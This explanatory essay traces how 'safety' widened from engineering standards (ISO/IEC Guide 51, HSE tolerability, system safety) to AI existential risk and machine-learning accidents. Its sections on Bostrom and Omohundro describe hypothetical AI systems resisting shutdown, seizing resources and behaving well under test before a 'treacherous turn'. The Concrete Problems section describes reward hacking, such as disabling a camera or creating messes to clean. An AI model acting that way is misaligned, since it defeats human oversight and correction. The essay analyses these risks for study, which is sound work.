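# How the meaning of "safety" in AI widened to cover injustice, existential risk and wellbeing

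## What safety means in engineering

In engineering, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the word much more broadly. Depending on the writer, AI safety means keeping a self-driving car from crashing, a hiring tool from discriminating, a future system from causing human extinction, or a chatbot from worsening a lonely user's distress.

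The engineering sense of "safety" is older than the others, and engineers have written it into standards, so it serves as a baseline for comparing them. Fearnley and Habli (2025), researchers at the University of York, use it this way in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that the word's meaning has gradually widened. They take the definition from safety science, the field of research and engineering practice concerned with how accidents happen and how to prevent them. They start there because much AI safety research borrows that field's methods, industry already works to the definition, and safety engineers broadly agree on it. They acknowledge that it is one understanding of safety among several, though a dominant one in industry.

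### The definition and its standards

The earliest work that Fearnley and Habli cite for the definition is *Of Acceptable Risk*, a 1976 book by the American scientist William Lowrance. Lowrance held that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. His definition combines two tasks that are easily confused. The first is to estimate, from evidence, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The second is to decide whether that risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle.

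The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) make the same division in Guide 51, which they issue to the committees that draft technical standards. The first edition, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Its introduction separates evaluating a risk, "an empirical scientific activity", from judging safety, which depends on factors such as the economic and educational background of the society concerned.

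The third edition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines four linked terms. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In a machine or an organisation, it is usually a state that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Safety* is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", with "tolerable" and "acceptable" treated as synonyms.

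If a factory's robot arm can swing at full speed while the gate to its enclosure is open, the system is in a hazardous state, even when the building is empty. The risk depends on how severe the harm would be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often the hazardous state arises, how often someone is within reach of the arm, and whether that person could jump clear.

In practice, engineers also rely heavily on IEC 61508 and the standards that particular industries have derived from it, such as ISO 26262 for cars. IEC 61508, whose full title is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), first appeared in 1998 and applies to electronic systems on which people's safety depends. According to Fearnley and Habli, all these standards rest on this same conception of safety. Some introductions to IEC 61508 have given a narrower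 version, in which damage to property or the environment matters because it may harm people.

The United States Department of Defense has its own standard, MIL-STD-882, whose first version dates from July 1969 according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information*. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a later revision, defines safety as the absence of any condition that could kill or injure people, make them ill through their work, destroy or damage equipment or other property, or harm the environment. Unlike the ISO/IEC definition, it does not include the word "unacceptable", so read literally, it means that nothing with a fuel tank is safe. The standard mentions acceptable risk only in its definition of the next term, "system safety", which is the work of reaching an acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. The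 previous revision, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), defines both terms in almost the same words.

The military standard and Guide 51 list nearly the same harms, but the standard uses "safety" to mean an ideal, while Guide 51 uses it to mean a compromise. Guide 51 notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which no product can be. It therefore advises committees to use the word less, writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering", so that the name describes what the product does and nobody reads it as a guarantee.

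### Who decides what is acceptable

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context on the basis of "the current values of society", but it does not specify who decides what those values are. It also lists practical considerations, including cost and the other demands on a product, and calls for a review of the tolerable level when technology or knowledge makes a lower one affordable.

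The Department of Defense's 2012 standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate official, called the acceptance authority, will accept without further mitigation. Before that decision, engineers place each hazard in one of four severity categories and one of six probability levels. A matrix turns the pair into a rating from High down to Low, with a separate entry for eliminated hazards. If the rating is High or Serious, a representative of the people who will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts the risk. The matrix also contains value judgements. For instance, a death and a loss of ten million dollars both fall into the top severity category, "Catastrophic".

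Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes an upper region of risks that are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare cases, and a lower region of risks so small that the regulator would not usually require further action to reduce them. The middle region contains tolerable risks, which people put up with for a benefit such as employment or electricity, on the understanding that someone has assessed the risks properly, keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable, and reviews them periodically.

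HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries for risks of death. A worker's risk becomes unacceptable at about one in 1,000 a year. The limit for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, is one in 10,000 a year. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either group. HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

Public feeling can override calculations of risk altogether. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for commercial adventure activities, even though the record showed a low risk of death and such licensing was normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear plants. HSE presents this as a proper result of consultation, because people expect a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of the young. It also accepts that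 a hazard with a low average risk may be intolerable because it falls unfairly on the vulnerable. Fairness therefore mattered in engineering safety well before anyone applied the word "safety" to biased software, but only in how society shared out the risk of injury, since unfair treatment did not itself count as an injury.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot arm works in a fenced cell that runs for 2,000 hours a year. Its control system fails dangerously, letting the arm move when it should stand still, once in every 10 million hours of running. Somebody is inside the fence a tenth of the time, and when the failure catches a person there it kills in half of the cases. The yearly risk of death is the product of the four figures:

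2,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/100,000

The first two terms give the expected number of dangerous failures in a year, one in 5,000. Allowing for the chance that someone is present lowers this to one in 50,000, and allowing for the chance that they survive halves it to one in 100,000. The table compares the result with the regulator's boundaries and with two death rates that HSE reports for British workers in 1999/2000.

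| Yearly risk of death for one person | What the figure stands for |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit of tolerability for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit of tolerability for the public |
| 1 in 21,438 | Death rate in construction |
| 1 in 100,000 | The robot cell |
| 1 in 388,565 | Death rate in the service sector |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Upper edge of the broadly acceptable region |

The cell's risk is a hundredth of the limit for workers and ten times the level below which the regulator would no longer be concerned. It is in the tolerable region, though less comfortably than the first ratio suggests. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average British worker's total yearly risk of a fatal accident at work below one in 100,000, so this machine alone would more than double it.

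The answer also depends on whose risk one counts. If the same operator is always the person inside the fence, one in 100,000 is that operator's risk. If ten operators share the time equally, each has a risk of one in a million, and the cell moves to the edge of the broadly acceptable region, though it is just as likely to kill somebody. The figure also depends on the failure rate. At 2,000 hours a year, 10 million hours is 5,000 years of work, so nobody can confirm the rate by watching one cell. Engineers infer it from data on components and from analysis of the design. If the true rate is ten times their estimate, the single operator's risk rises to one in 10,000.

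In the tolerable region, the operator of the cell has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 English court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, in which the judges weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The operator may leave out a precaution only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE explain that the presumption is in favour of taking the precaution, so, unlike in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the operator may have to take it even if the costs somewhat exceed the benefits. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five employees bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

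Most cases fall somewhere between those two, including the robot cell. Suppose a second interlock on the gate would cut the risk tenfold, to one in a million a year. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for such calculations, so the improvement is worth £9 a year, or £180 over twenty years, ignoring discounting and lesser injuries. The factory must be prepared to spend more than that, but there is no official formula for how much more. HSE reports that nuclear inspectors use a rule of thumb, taking as their starting point costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers and up to ten times for high risks to the public. Three times £180 is £540, and fitting an extra interlock and maintaining it for twenty years could easily cost more.

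The calculation would allow the factory to leave out the second interlock, but HSE, the regulator, rules out using a cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing standards and good practice. If HSE recognises a second interlock as good practice for cells like this one, the factory has to fit it or show that some other measure works at least as well. For most workplaces, comparison with good practice is enough, and no calculation is needed. Formal calculation is for high hazards and for new technology, where there is no good practice to copy.

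An American military programme would use a different procedure from the British factory's to decide whether to accept the same risk. Over a twenty-year life, the cell has about one chance in 5,000 of killing someone. That best fits the level the Department of Defense calls "Remote", meaning unlikely but possible in the life of an item. Because the outcome would be fatal, the risk counts as "Serious", and the users' representative would have to agree before an official accepted it.

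### Safety belongs to the whole system

None of the four figures in the calculation describes the robot alone. How long people spend inside the fence depends on the shift pattern and how often the arm jams. Whether they survive may depend on how fast a colleague reaches the stop button. Safety engineers therefore assess the whole system in use, including people and organisations. This approach, called *system safety*, spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, *Risk of What?*, 2025). The Department of Defense's 2000 standard defined a system as an "integrated composite of people, products, and processes".

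Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to shape the current form of this approach. She treats safety as an emergent property, which arises from the way the parts interact, so nobody can establish it by checking the parts one at a time. Fearnley and colleagues conclude that, in AI, a claim about the "safety of the data" behind a model means nothing until someone specifies the context of use.

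This is also why safety differs from *reliability*, the likelihood that a component does what its specification requires for a given time. A light beam across the front of the robot cell might work for ten years without a fault, stopping the arm whenever someone crosses it. The cell is still unsafe if maintenance staff come in by a back door that has no beam. A robot that breaks down every week is unreliable, but it is quite safe if it always stops moving when it fails. One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in 1999. Sensors in the landing legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, as they were known to do. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its requirements allowed, and most probably shut the engines off about 40 metres above the ground. No part had broken, but the engineers had failed to foresee how the parts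 would act together.

*Security* is protection from deliberate harm. The Department of Defense's 2012 safety standard excludes such harm by defining a "mishap" as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury or damage. An intruder who takes over the robot's controller and swings the arm at someone has committed an attack, which is a matter for security staff. Careless or lazy use is still a safety matter. ISO/IEC require the drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted. In practice, safety also depends on security. A failure rate of once in 10 million hours covers only chance faults, so it is worthless if somebody can switch the interlock off at will.

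Engineers also agree on the order in which to try remedies. It is best to design the hazard out, for instance by making the arm too light and slow to injure anyone. Next come guards and interlocks, then alarms, and finally signs, procedures and training. ISO/IEC's reason for this order is that guards can fail and people may not follow instructions, whereas protection built into the product itself is likely to keep working. The Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone.

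Engineers often bring these elements together in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The case for the robot cell would start with that claim and break it into smaller ones: that the list of hazards is complete, that the interlock fails as rarely as the calculation assumes, and that staff spend only a tenth of the time inside. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as test results or gate records. The argument applies only to the stated use and setting. If the same cell were moved to a factory where staff are inside for half the day, the argument would no longer hold, even though the robot is unchanged. Much as the judges did in 1949, a safety case also places the burden of proof on those who want to run the system, so critics do not have to show that it is dangerous.

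### Earlier changes to the definition

The engineering meaning of safety has changed over the years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, and the environment is the clearest example. In 1990 ISO/IEC defined harm as "physical injury and/or damage to health or property", so a leaking tank that poisoned a river without harming people or property would not have counted. The second edition of the ISO/IEC guide, *Safety aspects* (1999), included the environment in its scope alongside people and property. Fearnley and colleagues attribute the recent attention to ecological damage to the climate crisis. That may explain why engineers now take it more seriously, but the standards already covered it by the end of the 1990s. In 2012 the Department of Defense went further and counted environmental damage from *planned* events as a mishap, although the word normally refers to accidents.

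It is less clear whether safety engineering counts mental harm, and the York researchers give two different accounts. Fearnley and Habli include severe psychological injury, such as trauma, among the harms that safety assessments have traditionally prioritised. According to Fearnley and colleagues, writing in January of the same year, the field assumed for decades that only physical harm mattered, and its interest in overload, fatigue and distraction is recent and peripheral. On this second account, engineers worry about a pilot's exhaustion because it may cause a crash, not because they count it as a harm in itself. The wording of Guide 51 can be read either way. Since 1990 it has included damage to "health" without restricting the term to the body, and by 2014 it had dropped the word "physical" before "injury".

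Workplace safety has since expanded beyond the engineering of machines. ISO 45001, the 2018 international standard for managing health and safety at work, defines injury and ill health to include harm to a person's mental condition. ISO 45003 followed in 2021 with guidance on psychosocial risks, such as excessive workload, isolation and harassment. Employers cannot be certified against ISO 45003, but it treats psychological health as part of safety at work.

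Consumer law has changed less. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) has applied since December 2024. Its preamble mentions the risk that digitally connected products may pose to mental health, especially children's, but its definition of a safe product refers only to the health and safety of consumers. The preamble can extend that definition only by guiding how courts interpret "health".

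Leveson's definition is more open than any of these. In the hazard analysis method she developed with colleagues, an accident involves a loss that stakeholders find unacceptable. Her list of possible losses starts with death and injury, but it can also include a failed mission, a damaged reputation or a leak of sensitive information. The glossary chapter *Definitions and Terminology* similarly defines harm to cover people, property and the environment, as well as any other loss that regulation or stakeholders consider "deleterious". If the people affected by a hiring tool regard discrimination as an unacceptable loss, an engineer who follows Leveson can add it to the list and analyse it like any other loss, without redefining safety. How far AI has stretched the word therefore depends a good deal on which engineers' definition one starts from.

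Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher on accidents and human performance, wants to change what safety specialists measure. In the usual view, which he calls Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. A Safety-II study of the robot cell would spend less time on the one failure in 10 million hours and more on the ordinary days when operators notice an odd noise, slow the line and carry on. Safety-II adds no new harm to the list, but it treats safety as a capacity rather than the absence of failures, and it relies less on the idea of unacceptable risk.

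Electropedia's *safety*, an entry in the IEC's official online vocabulary, gives the word's core meaning as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside", without listing any harms. According to a note in the entry, the meaning may change gradually when "safety" is combined with another word, as in "product safety", or completely, as in "safety belt". "AI safety" is another such compound, and the question is whether the meaning of "safety" has changed gradually or completely in it.

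The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the gradual widening of words that refer to harm. He distinguished two kinds, which Fearnley and Habli explain with his example of bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. *Vertical creep* extends a word to less severe cases of the same kind of thing, as when "bullying" came to include a single incident, an unintended slight, or an act against somebody of equal or greater power. *Horizontal creep* extends a word to new kinds of thing, as when "bullying" came to include the behaviour of adults in offices, shunning a colleague without threatening anyone, and online abuse. Adding the environment to Guide 51 was horizontal creep. Fatigue is harder to classify, because whether it is a milder case of damage to health or a new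 kind of harm depends on whether health has always included the mind.

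## The early AI safety movement and human extinction, 2000 to 2015

AI researchers were already defining "safe" systems in the 1990s, and they had in mind harms that a safety engineer would have recognized. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a program could follow the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Their examples are modest. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

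Under their scheme, the user lists conditions that the agent must never disturb, and the agent is safe if it guarantees to respect them all. A plan passes if none of its actions makes false a listed condition that was true at the start. The agent therefore doesn't have to fix existing problems, as long as it adds none. When a useful action would violate a condition, the agent can look for a way to avoid the violation, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it. If there is none, it must give up the action, even if that means disobeying an order. A weaker set of conditions covers tidiness, such as compressing files again after reading them, and orders take priority over these conditions.

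This definition does not allow for acceptable risk, which makes it closer to the US military's literal definition of safety than to Guide 51's. Weld and Etzioni could require a guarantee because they assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its starting point, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect, so there are no probabilities to weigh. They end by asking how the safety of agents relates to the software safety that Nancy Leveson had described in 1986, but do not answer the question.

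### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

The people who worried about extinction at first described their aim as "friendly" AI rather than AI "safety". In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) called for systems whose goals are benevolent and remain so while the system rewrites its own program. He distrusted rules like Asimov's because a machine cleverer than its designers could find ways around any rule that its goals gave it no reason to follow.

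The word "safety" became prominent with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The university's *Heading off catastrophe* credits him with having "literally coined the term" AI safety. Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) traces the coinage to a paper he gave at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki. Neither source is neutral, since one is his employer and the other was giving him a prize, and neither cites a search of earlier writing. Both words are common, so somebody may well have combined them before him. His paper is at least an early use, and its title names a field of "artificial intelligence safety engineering".

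Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe "even under recursive self-improvement", meaning while they repeatedly redesign themselves. He opposed machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements. He wrote, in a passage that MIRI quoted when interviewing him, that machines should be "inherently safe and law abiding" rather than debate right and wrong. Engineers would recognise the preference for safety by design, but the demand for proof goes well beyond what a safety case requires.

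Yampolskiy and Fox (2013), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, combined this vocabulary with Yudkowsky's programme. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute. He and Yampolskiy rejected proposals to limit the damage by constraining a machine's behaviour, as Weld and Etzioni had proposed, and wanted agents built to maximise what humans value.

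In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that for as long as the phrase "AI safety" has existed, people have defined it as mainly or only about catastrophes from future systems. Their evidence is a passage from MIRI about machines whose incentives "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. They give no date for it, and the lines they quote do not contain the phrase "AI safety". Yampolskiy's paper is better evidence for their claim because it is mainly about self-improving machines.

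Catastrophe may never have been the only meaning of "AI safety". Yampolskiy counted the computer scientist Diana Gordon's 1998 work as an early contribution to his field. Her work dealt with verifying that software agents still behave as required after they have learned something new. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) compiled a timeline of failures by existing AI systems, which they called "safety failures" and rated no more critical than ordinary breaches of computer security. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right about the emphasis of the early texts, but the broader sense was there too. The idea of a safe AI agent is at least seventeen years older than the Thessaloniki paper.

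### The argument for extinction

The fear that machines might displace people is much older than either phrase. *History of AI Risk Thought* traces it to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines could replace humans as the dominant agents on Earth. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of a coming "dominance of the machine", as Wang (2024) recounts in *Contesting AI Safety*. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an improved successor, which could do the same again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

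The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the modern argument to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument starts from a highly capable system that pursues a goal different from what people want. This can happen without anyone intending it. Weld and Etzioni's software agent did exactly what its instruction said, but the instruction left out the value of the files. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which has no reason to spare anything it could use as material. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm drew on psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex for anyone to write down with confidence.

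Critics reply that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand that nobody wants a planet of paperclips. Bostrom responds with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system could understand what its designers meant and still pursue a different goal. This answers the objection, but it shows only that a capable system with a harmful goal is possible. How likely engineers are to build one depends on how they give systems their goals, and in 2014 nobody knew how such systems would work.

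Money, computing power and raw materials will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, and being switched off will usually prevent it from doing so. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, and Bostrom named it *instrumental convergence*. On this view, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to cure cancer would both resist shutdown because it would stop them from achieving their goals, even if they hated no one and didn't value their own existence.

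The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2015 that people who imagine such scenarios project the psychology of a domineering male onto intelligence. Evolution gave some animals a drive for power, he argued, but programs have no such ancestry. This objection fails because the argument is that an AI would seek power as a means to its goals, not that it would have a drive for power. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a stronger objection in 2012, that developers could build "tools" that work out a plan and display it, leaving people to decide whether to act. Yudkowsky and Bostrom answered that a powerful search for plans may find one that works for reasons its users cannot follow and has consequences they would never have approved. A system with an open-ended goal and years to pursue it also has far more use for extra resources than one with a small task and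 a deadline.

The last step is that people may be unable to correct the error. If capabilities grow as fast as Good imagined, there may be no time to do so. Bostrom added that a system with harmful goals would have reason to behave well while it was still weak, so a good record in tests would be poor evidence of its later behaviour. He used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system stops cooperating. Yampolskiy (2019) argues that every security system in ordinary software eventually fails and people repair the damage, but that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

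Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged this step in a long public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms improving many systems a little at a time, so that no single system would get far ahead of the rest. Early failures would then be small enough to learn from, and people could make AI safer the way they made aviation safer, by investigating accidents. Yudkowsky thought that one system could improve itself so quickly that the rest would never catch up, in which case the first serious accident could cause human extinction. The argument depends more on this disagreement than on either of the earlier ones.

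### Existential risk

Bostrom gave the feared outcome its name and its definition. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 article, he defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four groups:

- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a *crunch*, people survive, but something permanently prevents them from developing into what he called posthumanity, a civilisation with far greater abilities than ours.
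- In a *shriek*, some form of posthumanity comes about, but only a narrow and undesirable version of what was possible.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation develops in a direction that gradually destroys what people value.

AI appears under more than one of these headings. A badly programmed superintelligence counts as a bang if it kills everyone, and as a shriek if it keeps people alive but permanently sets their future according to somebody's mistaken instructions.

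The engineering baseline already covers the bang, because it counts death as a harm. It does not cover every shriek, because people who had permanently lost control over their future could still be healthy and well housed in a clean environment, and an inspector working from Guide 51 would then find no harm. Bostrom's definition also depends on a view of what humanity ought to become. Someone who would be content for people to live much as they do now, for as long as the Earth allows, has no reason to regard every crunch as a catastrophe. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, avoid referring to posthumanity and define "AI existential safety" as preventing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. Anyone applying that definition needs a moral theory to make the comparison.

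An engineer would struggle to treat human extinction like other risks, even other risks of death. The robot cell's failure rate came from data on its components, but there is no comparable data on extinctions caused by AI, and nobody would survive human extinction to record it. Someone can still assign a probability to each step of the argument and multiply them, as with the robot cell. If the harmful goal, the pursuit of power and the failure of correction each have a one in ten chance, given the steps before, the result is one in 1,000. If each has a one in two chance, the result is one in eight, which is 125 times as high. Both sets of inputs are judgements, and no component test can decide between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count such attempts to quantify the risk as legitimate AI safety research, but say the attempts do not recognisably use engineering methods.

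Engineers also rely on learning from accidents. The good practice that regulators require of factories is largely based on what went wrong elsewhere. Nobody would be left to revise the standards after human extinction, so protection against it has to work the first time.

Writers also disagree about what would be lost in human extinction. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends a history that might have continued for a very long time. He expected most people to think the opposite, but many writers on existential risk agree with him. Safety standards count harm to people who exist or will exist, but not the loss of people who will never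 be born. People who reject Parfit's view can still take the risk seriously, because extinction would kill billions, but they have less reason to put it ahead of all other risks.

### A one-in-a-million risk of extinction

A small calculation shows how far the two ways of thinking can diverge. Suppose that AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in any given year. That is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it, and it falls exactly at the upper edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region. With a world population of about 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is

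8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 a year.

Removing the risk would be worth £8 billion a year if HSE's 2001 British value of about £1 million for each death prevented were applied worldwide. So a regulator considering the risk to each person could reasonably leave it alone, while one considering the total risk could justify spending a great deal to reduce it.

The figure of 8,000 is an average over many years in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does. A machine that killed 8,000 people in separate accidents every year would produce the same average and the same risk for each person, but hardly anyone would consider it equally bad.

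To judge the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, engineers plot the number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many, and draw a line above which the risk is intolerable. The line slopes downwards because larger accidents have to be rarer. HSE proposed one point on such a line in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, where an accident that kills 50 or more people at an industrial site is intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 a year. The line is often extended so that ten times the deaths requires a tenth of the frequency. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is stricter and requires a hundredth. The table extends both lines to an accident that kills everyone.

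| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, extending HSE's point | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

On the British line, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is 800,000 times too high, even though the risk to each person is barely large enough to concern a regulator. The last row is not a serious standard, because engineers designed these curves for chemical plants and dams, and no evidence could show that a technology's yearly risk is below one in 800 billion. The curves do support the view that a catastrophe deserves more attention than its contribution to each person's risk suggests. They can't be used to assess Bostrom's other outcomes. A future in which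 people survive but have no control over it involves no deaths, so it can't be plotted on the graph.

The movement's founders also thought the risk was far above one in a million. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, from all causes together, below 25 per cent. Twenty years later, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A 50 per cent chance of a billion deaths would expose each person to a risk of about one in 16, whereas HSE's limit for members of the public is one in 10,000 a year. Yudkowsky thought existing methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so these odds would be a great improvement, but he was not suggesting that they were tolerable in HSE's sense.

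### The community that adopted the phrase

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the people who held these views became a field. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and trace its beginnings to the early 2000s. Its members drew on the study of existential risk and on two related movements. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

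Shazeda Ahmed said on the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that she and four colleagues at Princeton began their research in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund to find out who was working on AI safety. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund. Their published study is a qualitative analysis of the AI safety community's online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. It examines how the community develops and maintains itself, and largely leaves aside the parallel community of AI ethics.

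They found that these activities reinforce one another. A student reads *Superintelligence*, joins a campus group, gets career advice, takes a job at an AI company, and then reads and posts research on the same forums that first attracted them. Ahmed told Overthink that members came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy. Much of their research appeared online without peer review, and they built quickly on one another's posts because they thought the matter urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual system outside universities, and suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths when they left its burdens behind.

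Ahmed and colleagues write that practitioners in the AI safety community are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events" that deploying machine learning could cause. Their search started from a fund committed to effective altruism, so it tended to find effective altruists, and the study cannot show how many AI researchers elsewhere used "safety" differently. It also describes the community mainly as it was around 2022, when it had far more money than in Yudkowsky's early years.

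However, a source from inside the community supports the same conclusion. *Alignment and safety part one*, a 2021 doctoral thesis by a long-standing member, says that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk from AI. By 2021 "AI alignment", meaning the effort to make a system's goals match what people want, had become more popular, and the thesis called it the more specific term for that work. "AI safety" had become less specific because machine-learning researchers had also been using it since about 2015 for much more ordinary accidents.

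## Accidents in learning systems, 2016 to 2019

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a system until it fits a set of examples or earns a high numerical reward, so engineers do not write out its behaviour rule by rule. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how such systems could cause accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper, by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, helped attach the phrase "AI safety" to failures unrelated to extinction.

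They define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. The designer had a task in mind, but the system built for it did something harmful that nobody expected. Like the American military's definition of a mishap, this leaves out deliberate harm. It lists no particular kinds of harm, but most of the paper's examples involve damage or injury that Guide 51 would cover. The authors illustrate five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

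- *Negative side effects.* A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short-circuit a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such possibility.
- *Reward hacking.* If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. If it earns reward for cleaning up, it can make messes to clean. If the designer judges its work by how much bleach it uses, it can pour the bleach down the drain.
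- *Scalable oversight.* The designer wants an office that would please somebody who inspected it for hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training attempt. The robot has to learn from cheaper signals, such as visible dirt, and still throw away sweet wrappers while keeping lost phones.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot learns partly by trying things out. It can safely try different ways of mopping, but not putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
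- *Distributional shift.* The robot may work in conditions that differ from its training. If it learned in a factory, it may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap because it has never come across an animal.

Side effects and reward hacking come from an objective that omits or mismeasures part of what the designer wants. Oversight is a problem when the designer can judge the robot's behaviour correctly but can't practically do so often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from unsuitable examples.

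Weld and Etzioni had asked the user to list everything an agent must not disturb. Amodei and colleagues hoped to avoid the list by penalising change in general, but explained why this is hard. A robot that loses reward whenever the room differs from its starting state will try to stop people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but a robot holding a heavy box can cause harm by doing nothing. A third approach is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. One standard measure counts the outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts power to a million homes scores very low because it offers only two. A robot penalised this way might also break a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

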